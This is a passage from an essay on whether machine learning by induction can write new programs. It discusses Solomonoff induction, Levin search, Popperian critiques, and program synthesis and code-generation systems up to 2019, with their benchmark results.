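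The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is the same eliminating and reweighting as with the five list rules, but with infinitely many candidates.

Any hypothesis that makes definite predictions by a computable procedure can be written as a program in this language. Every program has a finite length, so its weight is greater than zero. Deutsch is still right that updating cannot add a hypothesis to the list, but this list already contains every computable hypothesis.

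The method also learns quickly, in that it makes few mistakes. Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s produced by a program of k bits. That program is never ruled out, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−k). Each time the method gives the symbol that comes next a probability of a half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts no higher than 1, this can happen at most k times, however long the sequence is.

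Deutsch's calendars are not a problem for this kind of induction. A program that keeps adding one to the year is presumably shorter than one that adds one but never changes the first two digits, so it gets more weight, and it predicts that 2000 will follow 1999. The case also bears directly on (2), because the method arrived at a program even though its only examples were years.

The method is still biased toward programs that are short in the language its user chose. If a translator of c bits lets the first language run programs from a second, any program in the second language needs at most c extra bits in the first. The choice of language therefore hardly matters with plenty of data, but it can decide the answer when there are only a few examples.

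Nobody can carry out this method, because finding the surviving programs would require running all of them, and some run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can pick out the programs that never finish. Running the programs for longer will turn up more survivors, but nobody can ever know that the list is complete.

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search algorithm for problems whose answers are easy to check. In round i, it runs every program of length ℓ up to i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and checks any answer produced. Shorter programs get more time, and a program that never finishes cannot hold up the others because its time in each round is limited. If some program of ℓ bits takes t steps to produce a correct answer and check it, the search succeeds within about 4 × t × 2^ℓ steps.

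For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this comes to about four billion steps, or four seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. For a 100-bit program, it comes to about 5 × 10³³ steps, which would take the same computer more than ten million times the age of the universe. Even 100 bits is very little, since the name "sort_numbers" alone takes up 96 bits in an ordinary text file.

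### Whether machine learning is induction at all

These results count against (2), but some writers reject (1) instead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* takes the usual view and calls machine learning "automated induction". *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) disagrees. It argues that a learner only selects a hypothesis that fits the training set, and that the induction happens afterwards, when somebody applies the hypothesis to new cases. The distinction is fair, but it changes little here, because a test on held-out problems measures the two steps together.

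Nielson and Elton (2021) offer a more thorough alternative in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*. They accept Popper's view of science and argue that most machine learning already works by conjecture and refutation. Their general recipe is to start with a problem, propose solutions, measure how well each one does, keep the better ones, and repeat. It covers both biological evolution and a single-celled paramecium that tries one direction after another until nothing blocks its way.

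They find the recipe twice in deep learning. In the outer loop, engineers start a network with random weights and choose settings such as the step size. The inner loop trains the network with a method called gradient descent. When the error stops falling, the engineers try other settings. Each new set of weights counts as a conjecture, and the error measurement is its test.

This is persuasive about the outer loop, where people try things and throw most of them away, but less so about the inner loop. In gradient descent, the training examples determine the direction in which each weight moves, which looks much like the "instruction from without" that Popper said did not exist. Nielson and Elton avoid the problem by allowing variants to arise in any way, but a recipe that broad excludes very little. They also admit exceptions, such as a naive Bayes classifier, which calculates probabilities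 from the data by a fixed formula without trying variants, and a straight line fitted to data by solving equations directly. They say that deep learning "may well be a mixture of both" and describe most trained models as predictive rules of thumb that explain nothing.

Norton doubts that conjecture and refutation can work without induction. He repeats an objection that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made in 1935. When a theory fails, a scientist can choose its replacement from a huge range of possible theories, most of them hopeless, and judging which are promising already requires induction. A second objection comes from Wesley Salmon, Reichenbach's student, who asked why anyone should act on a theory's predictions if all that can be said for it is that nobody has refuted it yet. The same question applies to software, because a user who runs a program on a new input infers from the tests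 it has passed that it will probably work, and a strict follower of Popper is not entitled to that inference.

Norton's own solution is to drop the idea of a universal rule of induction. He argues that each inference is justified by some fact about its subject. Darwin could reason from pigeon breeding to natural selection because animals inherit traits and nature, like a breeder, affects which of them survive. This fits well with the no-free-lunch theorem, since a learner succeeds when its bias matches the facts of its subject. Norton also holds that how somebody came to propose a theory doesn't affect how strongly the evidence supports it. If he is right, whether a program works doesn't depend on whether a person guessed it or a machine inferred it.

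Miller sides with Popper and calls machine learning an engineering achievement "devoid of methodological significance". In his view, any inference that is not a deduction is either a plain guess or a procedure that somebody has guessed will suit the task. An inductive bias is a guess of the second kind, and he thinks its success does nothing to justify induction. His view does not support (2), however, because Miller denies that experience can ever suggest a hypothesis, to people or to anything else. He thinks experience can only exclude hypotheses, as the training pairs did in the table.

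Miller does say that guesses, unlike inferences, follow no rules, and a computer program always follows rules. But Deutsch, at least, does not think that following rules prevents a program from having ideas. He accepts that an AGI that relied on random numbers would still be an AGI if it used numbers from a fixed formula instead.

### Who supplies the guesses

Deutsch's side can accept that a learner tries out guesses and still object that its programmers supplied them. Deutsch observes that chess programs improved because people found ways to restrict them more and more narrowly to promising moves. He thinks that for an AGI, by contrast, "the whole space of ideas must be open". Larson makes a similar complaint about AlphaGo. In a passage from his book that the blog post *yikes ive been peirced ive been abducted* (2021) reproduces, he argues that DeepMind's team used its own abductive inferences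 to design the system, and that these came "from outside the inductive framework".

In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) extend the objection to models that generate text and images. Training pushes such a model to produce samples like its training data, whereas Einstein's theory of gravity was quite unlike Newton's, since it has no gravitational force. They treat inductivism and Bayesianism as "two sides of the same coin", because in both, each new observation merely adjusts what the system predicts.

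Velthoven and Marcus imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the dogs are nearly always on grass. It may end up treating any picture with a green background as a picture of a dog. They use this example to show that the network has no explanation of what a dog is, and they are right about that. But the example also complicates the charge, because no programmer supplied or wanted the green-background rule. It was one of countless possible rules in the space the programmers supplied.

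A space can also be completely open. Deutsch himself holds that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. If so, some program can produce any idea a person could have, and a designer who supplies a universal language excludes none of those ideas. Solomonoff's method and Levin's search are open in this sense. A language model that writes Python nearly is, because the standard formula for turning its scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Unless its designers filter the output, every program short enough for the model to write has some chance of appearing.

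Deutsch also replies that human thought is a search without a predetermined objective, since people revise their aims as they go. A system that writes a program to meet a specification is given its objective, but so is a programmer who works for a client. The reply may show that such a system is not a general intelligence, which concerns (5) and (6), but the system's programs could still be new.

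The remaining objection is about efficiency. Nielson and Elton call Solomonoff induction "incomputable and hard to approximate", and the figures for Levin's search support them. A program of 125 characters takes up about 1,000 bits, so under Solomonoff's weights it might start with a probability of around 2^(−1000), which is too low for any search to find it. If a model had learned enough from existing code to give the same program a probability of one in a million, an engineer could draw a few million samples, test each against the specification and expect to find it. Reichenbach's point about promising conjectures also applies here, since the model's training would direct the search towards programs worth trying. The training set need not contain the program itself, but it must contain enough about programs in general to make the right one far more likely than chance. Only experiments can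 show whether the training sets of 2019 did.

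## Programs found by search

Long before 2019, many systems wrote programs without learning anything from examples. They searched through candidate programs until they found one that met the specification. Levin's search covers every possible program and is far too slow to find any but the tiniest, so practical systems need a way to avoid trying most candidates.

### Search without learning

One way to guide the search is counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one part of the system proposes a program and another part, the checker, looks for an input on which the program fails. Every later proposal must handle that input correctly.

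Suppose the specification requires the output to be one of two whole numbers, x and y, and not smaller than either. The language has only x, y, addition and "if … < … then … else …", and the system always proposes the shortest program that fits its examples so far.

| Round | Proposed program | Failing input (x, y) | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
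| 3 | x + y | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | if x < y then y else x | none | | |

In the fourth round, the checker proves that no failing input exists. The program returns y if x is less than y and returns x otherwise, so it always returns the maximum of the two. The system used three examples and had no program to copy, yet it found one that is correct for infinitely many inputs.

Armando Solar-Lezama developed this method in the 2000s for a system called Sketch, in which a programmer outlines a program and leaves holes for the machine to fill. Others later adapted Sketch to grade programming homework and turn hand-drawn diagrams into code, according to *Toward artificial intelligence that learns to write code*, a June 2019 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

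FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, brought synthesis to people who do not program. A user with a column of names types "Smith, John" next to "John Smith", and FlashFill looks for a program that makes the same change and runs it on the rest of the column. Programs in its language mostly cut out pieces of text and join them, so FlashFill can look separately for a program that produces "Smith", one that produces the comma and space, and one that produces "John". If each piece had a thousand candidates, checking them separately would take 3,000 tests, compared with a billion for checking every combination.

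Superoptimisers search for faster machine code. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions by following rules that its programmers wrote, and the result is rarely the best possible. In 1987 Massalin published a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gave the same results as the original on a set of tests. Its best-known discovery was a four-instruction way to find whether a number is positive, negative or zero. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that Massalin's program could handle sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only when limited to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction.

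Schkufza and his co-authors gave up on trying everything. Their system, STOKE, starts with a working program, changes it at random and gives each version a cost:

cost = errors + estimated running time.

The errors are the number of output bits that differ from the original program's on some test inputs. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) explains that the running time can be estimated by adding up the delay of each instruction. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. If β is 0.5, a change that adds 2 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted. If STOKE never accepted such changes, the search would stop at the first program that no single change could improve. A program that passes the tests may still be wrong on other inputs, so STOKE sends its most promising candidates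 to a verifier, which tries to prove that they always do the same as the original.

The team tried STOKE on a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It started from 116 lines of unoptimised code and found a version with 11 instructions. This version was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times as fast as the code from gcc, a standard compiler, with all its optimisations switched on. It was also slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. The compiler's code did four multiplications and combined the results, whereas STOKE's did the whole multiplication with a single instruction. The processor's designers had provided that instruction, so finding a use for it was a much smaller discovery than quicksort.

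Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the 1990s, is modelled on evolution. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version that starts with 100 random strings of code and scores each one. Strings with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The system cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their ends, so that ABCDEF and UVWXYZ might produce ABCXYZ and UVWDEF. Then it makes a few random changes to the offspring and repeats the process. This only works if nearly correct programs score better than those that are far from correct, since otherwise the scores can't guide selection.

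Marks argued that a program can write a better program only if the programmer tells it how. STOKE is a fairly clear counterexample. Its makers specified how to search and how to score the results, but not how to do the multiplication. It would still fail his test of creativity, because they built it to find faster code and it did. STOKE is not evidence against premise (4), that learning systems cannot write new programs, because it does not learn.

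### Learning where to look

Most of these systems also do not get faster with practice. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict from a few inputs and outputs which functions the program would need. Their language has 34 building blocks for handling lists of whole numbers, such as "sort", "reverse" and "multiply by four".

In one problem, the input is the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. A person might notice that the output numbers are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order. These are clues to the program, which keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the result. The network learns to recognise such clues and gives each building block a probability. The search starts with the most probable blocks and adds the next one whenever it fails.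 If searching through programs of T steps with C building blocks takes time proportional to C^T, halving C makes a five-step search 32 times as fast. A wrong prediction slows the search but does not rule out the answer, because the search will eventually add the missing block.

Balog and colleagues used a stricter test than most, making sure that every test program behaved differently from every training program on at least one input. They used 500 test programs of three steps each. With the network's help, the search solved 60% of them in at most 27 milliseconds each, compared with 861 milliseconds when it tried functions in order of how common they were overall. They then tested five-step programs, of which there are about ten billion, using a network trained only on four-step programs. The guided search was again much faster, while the unguided one sometimes reached its limit of 10,000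 seconds.

They also wrote programs in this language for nine problems modelled on those in easy programming contests. In one, a shopper wants to buy a painting for each of k friends as cheaply as possible, and the program sorts the prices, takes the first k and adds them up.

So by 2016 a system that learned from examples was finding programs with new functions. But its network never wrote a program, and the search could have found the same programs without the network if given more time. When Balog and colleagues trained a network to write the whole program, it needed up to 292 seconds per problem to solve 20% of the three-step tests, while the best guided search needed 1.3 milliseconds.

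*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) got much better results with a network that writes whole programs. The network was trained on 256 million randomly generated programs in a language similar to FlashFill's, in which a program joins up to ten expressions. For each new task, the network wrote up to 1,000 candidates, and the system ran them on the examples and discarded those that failed.

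The test set had 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. The system received four examples of each and had to get another six exactly right. It solved 92%, compared with 34% for the best earlier network, which used a less expressive language. Excel's own FlashFill also scored 92%, but its makers had developed it on those same tasks. When Devlin and colleagues added typing errors to the examples, their system still scored 80% and FlashFill only 6%.

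The paper did not report a score for unguided search, but it would have had little chance. The language has about 30 million different expressions, so there are about 9 × 10¹⁴ ways to join just two of them. With 100 candidates per task, the network took about 0.3 seconds and still scored 89%.

It is less certain here than in DeepCoder that the training set excluded the answers. If the training programs were spread evenly across lengths, about 26 million of them had a single expression, close to the number of single expressions that exist. The network had therefore quite possibly trained on the answers to the easiest tasks, but this is much less likely for tasks that need several expressions.

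Devlin and colleagues also trained a similar network to produce the output text directly, without writing a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, against 81% for the comparable network that wrote programs. The two approaches differ in the same way as learning to sort and writing a sorting program. Writing programs has the practical advantage that a system can test each one on the examples it already has and discard it if it fails. It cannot check a directly predicted output this way.

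In *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*, Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019) built SketchAdapt, in which a network determines how much of a program to write and a search fills in the rest. For a program that picks out even numbers, the network might write "filter the list by" and leave a hole, which the search then fills with "the remainder after dividing by 2 is 0". During training, they drew a random time limit for each program and trained the network to leave as much blank as the search could fill within that limit. After training on three-step list programs, SketchAdapt did about as well on four-step ones as a guided search like DeepCoder's, and far better than a network alone.

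The best test of whether SketchAdapt could write new programs used AlgoLisp, a collection of programs with English descriptions. The training set contained 8,000 of these programs, none of which checked whether a number was odd, and the test set contained 635 problems that needed this check. SketchAdapt solved 29.8% of them, the network alone 1.1% and the guided search alone none. The training set still included checks for even numbers, which look for a remainder of 0 instead of 1. The new step was therefore small, but the network alone rarely made it.

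Ellis, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *Write, Execute, Assess*, built a system to write longer programs. People rarely get a long program right in one go, so the system runs its unfinished program after every line. One network proposes the next line, and a second estimates the program's chance of success from its output so far. The system works on many unfinished programs at once, dropping the unpromising ones and copying the others.

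Their main language draws pictures by adding and subtracting simple shapes, and the system must find a program that draws a given picture. They trained it on random scenes with up to 13 shapes, then tested it on flat scenes with up to 30 and solid ones with up to 20. The longest programs it found had 22 lines for a flat scene and 19 for a solid one. Each line of a program for a solid scene could take about 1.3 million forms, so there are around 10¹¹⁶ programs of 19 lines. But many of these draw nearly the same thing, and a program counted as a success if its picture overlapped the target by 90%. When the team removed parts of the system, none of the reduced versions found a program longer than three lines for a solid scene.

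The same method worked on text. The team wrote 87 difficult editing problems, such as turning "6/12/2003" into "date: 12 mo: 6 year: 2003". The system trained on programs of at most 30 steps but regularly found solutions with 40 or more. It solved more problems than earlier methods with a tenth of the searching.

### Learning without example programs

The networks described so far all trained on programs, most of which a computer had generated at random. Abolafia and colleagues gave their system no programs to train on. It writes in BF, a language that has only eight commands, each a single character, but can express any computation. One program it found is `,[,]-[,.]`, which skips the first of two lists and copies out the second. The first half reads numbers until it reaches the zero at the end of the first list. The minus sign then changes that zero to another number only because the second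 loop will not start on a zero.

At first the network writes mostly nonsense. The system runs each program, scores how close its output is to the right one, and keeps the ten best programs so far in a list called a priority queue. It trains the network to make those ten more likely, samples new programs and updates the list. The team ran the system 25 times on each of 26 tasks, with a limit of 20 million programs per run. The programs were 100 characters long, so there were 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible programs.

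| Method | Average successes in 25 runs | Successes that also passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Priority queue training | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The search didn't learn from example programs, so the researchers tested the programs it found on inputs they had held back. More than half of the successful programs failed on these inputs, including one that worked only on lists of up to six numbers. Priority queue training found no successful program for nine tasks, including dividing by two and removing duplicates.

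Even so, the successes are hard to reconcile with premise (2), that induction yields only what the examples contain, because the system had no example programs and learned only from its own earlier attempts and their scores. This is a simple form of Popper's trial and error, although Deutsch would object that the researchers fixed the objective in advance.

DreamCoder also had no example programs, and it extended its own language as it went. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, published it in June 2020, at the very end of the period, but their 2018 system EC² already combined its two main ideas. DreamCoder repeats three steps:

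1. It searches for programs that solve its training tasks, each of which is just a few inputs and outputs.
2. It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to its language as new functions.
3. It writes random programs in the enlarged language, runs them to create practice problems, and trains a network on these and on its earlier solutions to guide the next search.

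For lists of numbers, DreamCoder trained on 109 tasks and built a library of about 20 new operations. One of these finds the nth largest number in a list, using operations for the maximum and for filtering that the system had already built. With this operation, it could sort a list by finding the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. In the original language, the same program needs 32 calls, and the team calculated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

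A library helps so much because it makes programs shorter, which leaves far fewer to search. With ten functions to choose from at each call, there would be 10³² programs with 32 calls. With a library of 30 functions, there would be only 30⁵ programs with five calls, or 24.3 million, the same number as in the toy language.

DreamCoder's training tasks contained no programs, so it cannot have copied its sorting method, which is close to selection sort. In Boden's terms, the method is new to the system but not to history. It also comes close to the sorting milestone in the surveys of researchers, although that milestone called for efficient Python code and DreamCoder's program was neither efficient nor written in Python.

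### Short programs and exact specifications

If "new program" means new text or a new function, (4) was already false in 2019. Defenders of (4) could fairly say of DeepCoder that the search wrote the programs and the network only guided the search, but RobustFill's network wrote every token. RobustFill still depended on checking, since when it could offer only one candidate, that candidate fitted the examples about half the time. Chollet would have little reason to object, since his doubts were about networks working alone.

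None of these systems could write anything close to the codebase in his example. Each extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs, and learning only lowers the multiplier. According to the MIT article on SketchAdapt, the system could write only very short programs because longer ones took too much computation. Balog and colleagues said their system could solve only the simplest contest problems, not those that needed more complex algorithms.

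The languages were small because every added function gives the search more to try. STOKE could not handle loops. DeepCoder's programs could contain them only inside ready-made functions such as "sort", and the drawing and text-editing programs of 2019 had neither loops nor conditions. BF effectively has both, but the programs written in it were only 100 characters long.

Each system also needed a specification that a computer could check automatically. Examples are easy to check, but they may not settle what the user wants, as with the five list rules. Guessing a program from examples is also hard. On AlgoLisp, SketchAdapt solved 8.3% of the test problems from inputs and outputs alone, and 90.0% when it also had the English descriptions. But those descriptions often spell out the steps, as in one that asks for the median of a list "with its digits reversed". *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic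 Program Synthesis* (2025) still lists the lack of any correctness guarantee as a weakness of purely neural methods. A product description like Chollet's is even harder to work from, because no computer of the time could have tested whether a codebase satisfied it.

### Whether the designer did the creative work

A sceptic can accept all these results and still give the credit to people. People chose DeepCoder's 34 building blocks and decided what each program should do, so perhaps the machine only filled in the rest. Larson said much the same about the team behind AlphaGo.

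The objection has some force against the smaller languages. Ellis, Wong and colleagues themselves say that earlier systems depended on "a carefully engineered domain-specific language", a small language built for one kind of task, and that such a language is a strong bias tuned by hand. The painting problem is much easier in a language that already has "sort", "take the first k" and "add up".

But a programmer who works to a client's specification also uses a language and libraries that other people designed. If the credit for a program belonged to whoever supplied the language and the specification, she would deserve none, and her programs could not be a sign of her general intelligence either. That would undermine premise (5), which counts writing new programs among the abilities of a general intelligence.

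The objection is also weaker for some systems than others. STOKE wrote programs in the instruction set of an ordinary processor, which nobody had designed to make STOKE's search easier, and gcc's developers had the same instructions available. DreamCoder's designers gave it a starting language, but it built its own function for finding the nth largest number.

Solar-Lezama makes a comparison that could support the sceptic's view. In the MIT article he recalls that the makers of Fortran, a programming language of the 1950s, called it an "Automatic Coding System" and hoped it would write programs as well as people did. It took over the routine part of the work, and programmers moved on to the rest. Nobody now thinks a compiler is creative, even though it produces machine code that no one has written before, and synthesisers may come to look equally ordinary.

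Someone who writes in Fortran has already decided on the steps, and the compiler translates them. By contrast, a specification such as "the larger of x and y", or a few pairs of lists, states the result but not the steps, so the system has to come up with them. The human still chooses the problem, but this matters more for whether such a system is general than for whether its programs are new.

### Whether finding code is writing it

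The other objection is that finding a program by search is not writing one. Yegor Bugayenko, a programmer who blogs as yegor256, argued in *Fallacies of AI Driven Coding* (2022) that two later systems, DeepMind's AlphaCode and OpenAI's Codex, do not write code but "find" it. He pointed out that AlphaCode's makers described its task as searching a huge space of programs. He compared saying that such systems write code to saying that Google draws cats when somebody searches for a picture of one. If he is right, the objection applies at least as strongly to the systems of 2019, most of which explicitly searched for programs.

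The comparison with Google depends on two meanings of "find". Google finds a picture that somebody has already made and stored. The "space" of BF programs could not be stored anywhere, because 10⁹⁰ is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program in that space is only a possibility until the system writes out its characters, and nobody can test it before then. A mathematician finds a proof in this same sense, and people still consider her its author.

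Bugayenko also made the factual claim that the models match a description to solutions collected from public code. Tests of copying are needed to show whether a language model does this kind of retrieval. The claim is not true of DeepCoder, whose makers excluded every training program that behaved like a test program, or of the systems that never had any example programs.

The searches described here often find a correct program without any understanding of why it is correct. STOKE, for example, changes instructions at random, and the reason its multiplication works appears only in the verifier's proof. A critic might say that real writing requires such understanding. But people also write programs by trying things, running them and fixing what fails, as Ellis, Nye and colleagues observe. A programmer usually has better reasons for what she tries, so she needs far fewer attempts, and she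 may understand the result better, but both she and the machine produce a program that did not exist before.

Bugayenko did expect machine learning to help improve existing code, for example by making it faster or shorter. STOKE suggests that improving code is hard to distinguish from writing it. It started with 116 working lines and ended with 11 instructions that did the multiplication in a different way. Most programmers would say that a person who did this had rewritten the routine.

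## Neural models that wrote code from text in 2019

The search systems worked in small programming languages and from specifications that a computer could check. Other researchers trained neural networks to turn English into code in ordinary programming languages such as Python, Java and C++. This was closer to what Chollet had in mind, a model that turns a product description into code.

### One token at a time

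These networks write in the same way as a language model, except that each prediction also depends on a description, x. If the tokens of the program are y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the probability of the whole program is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x).

Suppose the training set has many Python functions that return `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list, and many that return `min(xs)`, the smallest. It also has plenty of lines that subtract one thing from another, but `max(xs) - min(xs)` appears nowhere. An engineer asks for a function that returns the spread of a list. With made-up probabilities, the model might write it like this:

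| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | `max` | 0.30 |
| `return max` | `(xs)` | 0.80 |
| `return max(xs)` | `-` | 0.10 |
| `return max(xs) -` | `min` | 0.40 |
| `return max(xs) - min` | `(xs)` | 0.90 |
| `return max(xs) - min(xs)` | end of line | 0.70 |

The product is about 0.006, so this line should appear about six times in a thousand samples. If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to ending the line after `max(xs)`, the familiar `return max(xs)` has a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.144 and should appear about 144 times. An engineer who ran all thousand samples on a few lists would probably find the new program among them.

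The network assigns 10% to the minus sign because it treats similar contexts similarly, and its training data included minus signs after other function calls. The same tendency also produces new nonsense, such as `max(xs) - print`. A model of this kind can therefore write new code easily, but making that code work is much harder.

A system that always took the most probable token would have stopped at `return max(xs)`. Many research systems instead used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished programs, extends each by a token and drops the least probable results.

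### Code for playing cards

*Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016) took its examples from computer versions of two card games, Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering. Each card has a name, some numbers and a sentence or two about its effect, and programmers had written a short piece of code for each one. For Hearthstone, the team trained a network on 533 cards and tested it on 66 others. The network could write code one character at a time or copy a word or number from the card, which helped with names it had never seen.

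The network reproduced the programmers' code exactly for three of the 66 test cards, or 4.5%. One of these was "Madder Bomber", which deals six damage. The training set contained "Mad Bomber", which has the same effect but deals three. For a card called "Preparation", the network copied the name and numbers correctly but wrote a valid effect unrelated to the card. Ling and colleagues said that effects very different from those in training often came out wrong.

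The code for "Madder Bomber" has new text and a new function, since no training card did the same thing. But the only new part of the design is one number, and the network copied the rest from a training card. A claim in 2016 that such networks only varied their examples would have been nearly right about this program.

Later systems did better by writing code as a tree, which records how the parts of a program fit together. A fixed procedure then turns the tree into text, so brackets always match. *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* and a system called the Abstract Syntax Network both took this approach in 2017. A well-formed program can still be wrong. In one example from *A Syntactic Neural Model*, the description gives a card's cost as 5, but the generated code sets it to 4.

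### Editing a stored program

*A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (Hashimoto, Oren and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that explicitly borrows from existing code. It first finds the training example whose code should be easiest to adapt. A network converts each description into a list of numbers, and is trained so that another network can rebuild the code from those numbers. Descriptions with similar numbers therefore tend to have similar code. A separate network, the editor, then reads the new description alongside the retrieved example and writes the new program token by token, copying from the example where that helps.

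For the card "Spellbreaker", which silences another card, the system retrieved "Dark Iron Dwarf", which changes another card's attack. The editor replaced the card's name, its effect and one of its numbers. The resulting code matched the programmers' code except that it omitted a line setting an option to its default value, so it would have behaved identically.

The table compares the systems on Hearthstone. BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens the output shares with the programmers' code, on a scale from 0 to 100.

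| System | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Closest stored card, unedited | 62.5 | 0.0% |
| Ling and colleagues | 65.6 | 4.5% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 70.0 | 9.1% |
| *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* | 75.8 | 16.2% |
| Abstract Syntax Network | 79.2 | 22.7% |

Hashimoto and colleagues also trained their system on 76,000 Python functions from GitHub. They removed duplicate files and kept each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. Given a description and the start of a function, the system retrieved a similar function and edited it, correctly predicting an average of 5.8 tokens in a row. A similar network without retrieval averaged 2.5, and copying the closest stored function without editing it averaged 4.7.

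It is debatable whether an edited program is new. "Spellbreaker" has a function that "Dark Iron Dwarf" lacks, and its text differs, so it passes both of those tests. Its structure is borrowed, but programmers also adapt old code, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out. The editor at least leaves a record of its source. A network that stores everything in its weights may borrow just as much, but no one could tell which example it used.

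### CoNaLa and the trouble with BLEU

CoNaLa, a 2018 benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether systems can write short pieces of Python from English descriptions. Given "check if all elements in list `mylist` are the same", a system might answer `len(set(mylist)) == 1`, which removes repeats and checks that one item is left. The benchmark has 2,379 training examples and 500 test examples, all checked by people, plus nearly 600,000 rougher pairs of text and code. Entrants could use other data, but nothing from the Stack Overflow questions in the test set.

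In *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018) describe collecting the pairs from that website, where programmers answer each other's questions. They treated every run of consecutive lines in an answer as a candidate and trained a classifier to pick the ones that did what the question asked. They noticed that many questions had several correct answers, but the benchmark scored each test output by BLEU against a reference answer.

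The organisers' first models scored 10.58 and 14.26, the second after extra training on 100,000 of the rougher pairs. Yin and Neubig (2019), in *Reranking for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had a model propose several answers and used a second step to choose the one that best fitted the request. This raised the score of a stronger model by up to 5.7 points. A HyperAI listing for the paper gives a BLEU of 30.11 and exact matches on 14 of 500 problems (2.8%).

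How many of the other 486 answers worked? Neither number can settle that, and the formula for BLEU shows why:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-token runs that do, and so on up to p₄ for four-token runs. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise.

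If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, the reference might be `return x if x > y else y`, which has eight tokens. A model might instead write `return x if x < y else y`, which returns the smaller number. This program matches the reference on seven of eight tokens, five of seven pairs, three of six triples and one of five runs of four. The product of these shares is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5, so the wrong program scores 50. Another model's correct program, `return max(x, y)`, scores 0 because it shares no pair of neighbouring tokens with the reference. Running both programs on the numbers 1 and 2 would show which one is correct.

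The card results have the same problem. A method that returned the closest stored card scored 62.5 BLEU with no exact matches, only 3.1 points below a network that got some cards exactly right. Ling and colleagues found that one change to their system lowered its BLEU from 65.6 to 59.7 but raised its exact matches by one card, from 4.5% to 6.1%.

Exact matching has the opposite problem, because it rejects correct programs that are written differently, such as the one for "Spellbreaker". Ling and colleagues acknowledged this, but they did not test the cards by running them because some effects are random or depend on the state of the game, which makes them hard to check automatically. These early results therefore measure how closely the networks' code matched programmers' code, but not how often it worked.

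### From pseudocode to C++

Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built the *SPoC* dataset to answer that second question. They collected 18,356 C++ programs, averaging 14.7 lines, that people had submitted for 677 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The dataset includes the contest's tests, an average of 38.6 per problem. The team paid 59 people to describe every line of the programs in pseudocode, an informal mixture of English and code.

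One of the examples sorts a list, and these are two of its lines:

| Pseudocode | C++ |
|---|---|
| for j = i + 1 to size of A exclusive | `for(int j = i+1; j < A.size(); j++) {` |
| swap A[i], A[min_i] | `swap(A[i], A[min_i]);` |

Between them, another line updates min_i, the position of the smallest number found so far. This is selection sort, and the pseudocode gives every step. The annotators wrote their descriptions from finished solutions, so a contestant had already made all the decisions about the algorithm and the network only had to translate each line.

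Even this was harder than compiling, since people write loosely. For "if s is half", the right code compares s with the word "half", but the network gave a higher probability to code that checked whether s divided by 2 was 0. It therefore produced up to 100 translations of each line. The system combined one translation per line into a program, starting with the most probable combination, and ran it on public tests. If the program failed, the system tried another combination. Most failures (88.7%) were programs that would not compile, so the team added ways to find the faulty line and avoid its current translation. The final program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

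The researchers held out 158 problems completely. They also held out all the work of seven annotators, to see whether the network could cope with unfamiliar ways of writing. Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, give the results separately for the two test sets:

| System | Attempts | Unseen problems | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulal and colleagues | 1 | 17.8% | 30.7% |
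| Kulal and colleagues | 100 | 34.2% | 53.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1 | 31.0% | 45.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 100 | 45.9% | 62.6% |

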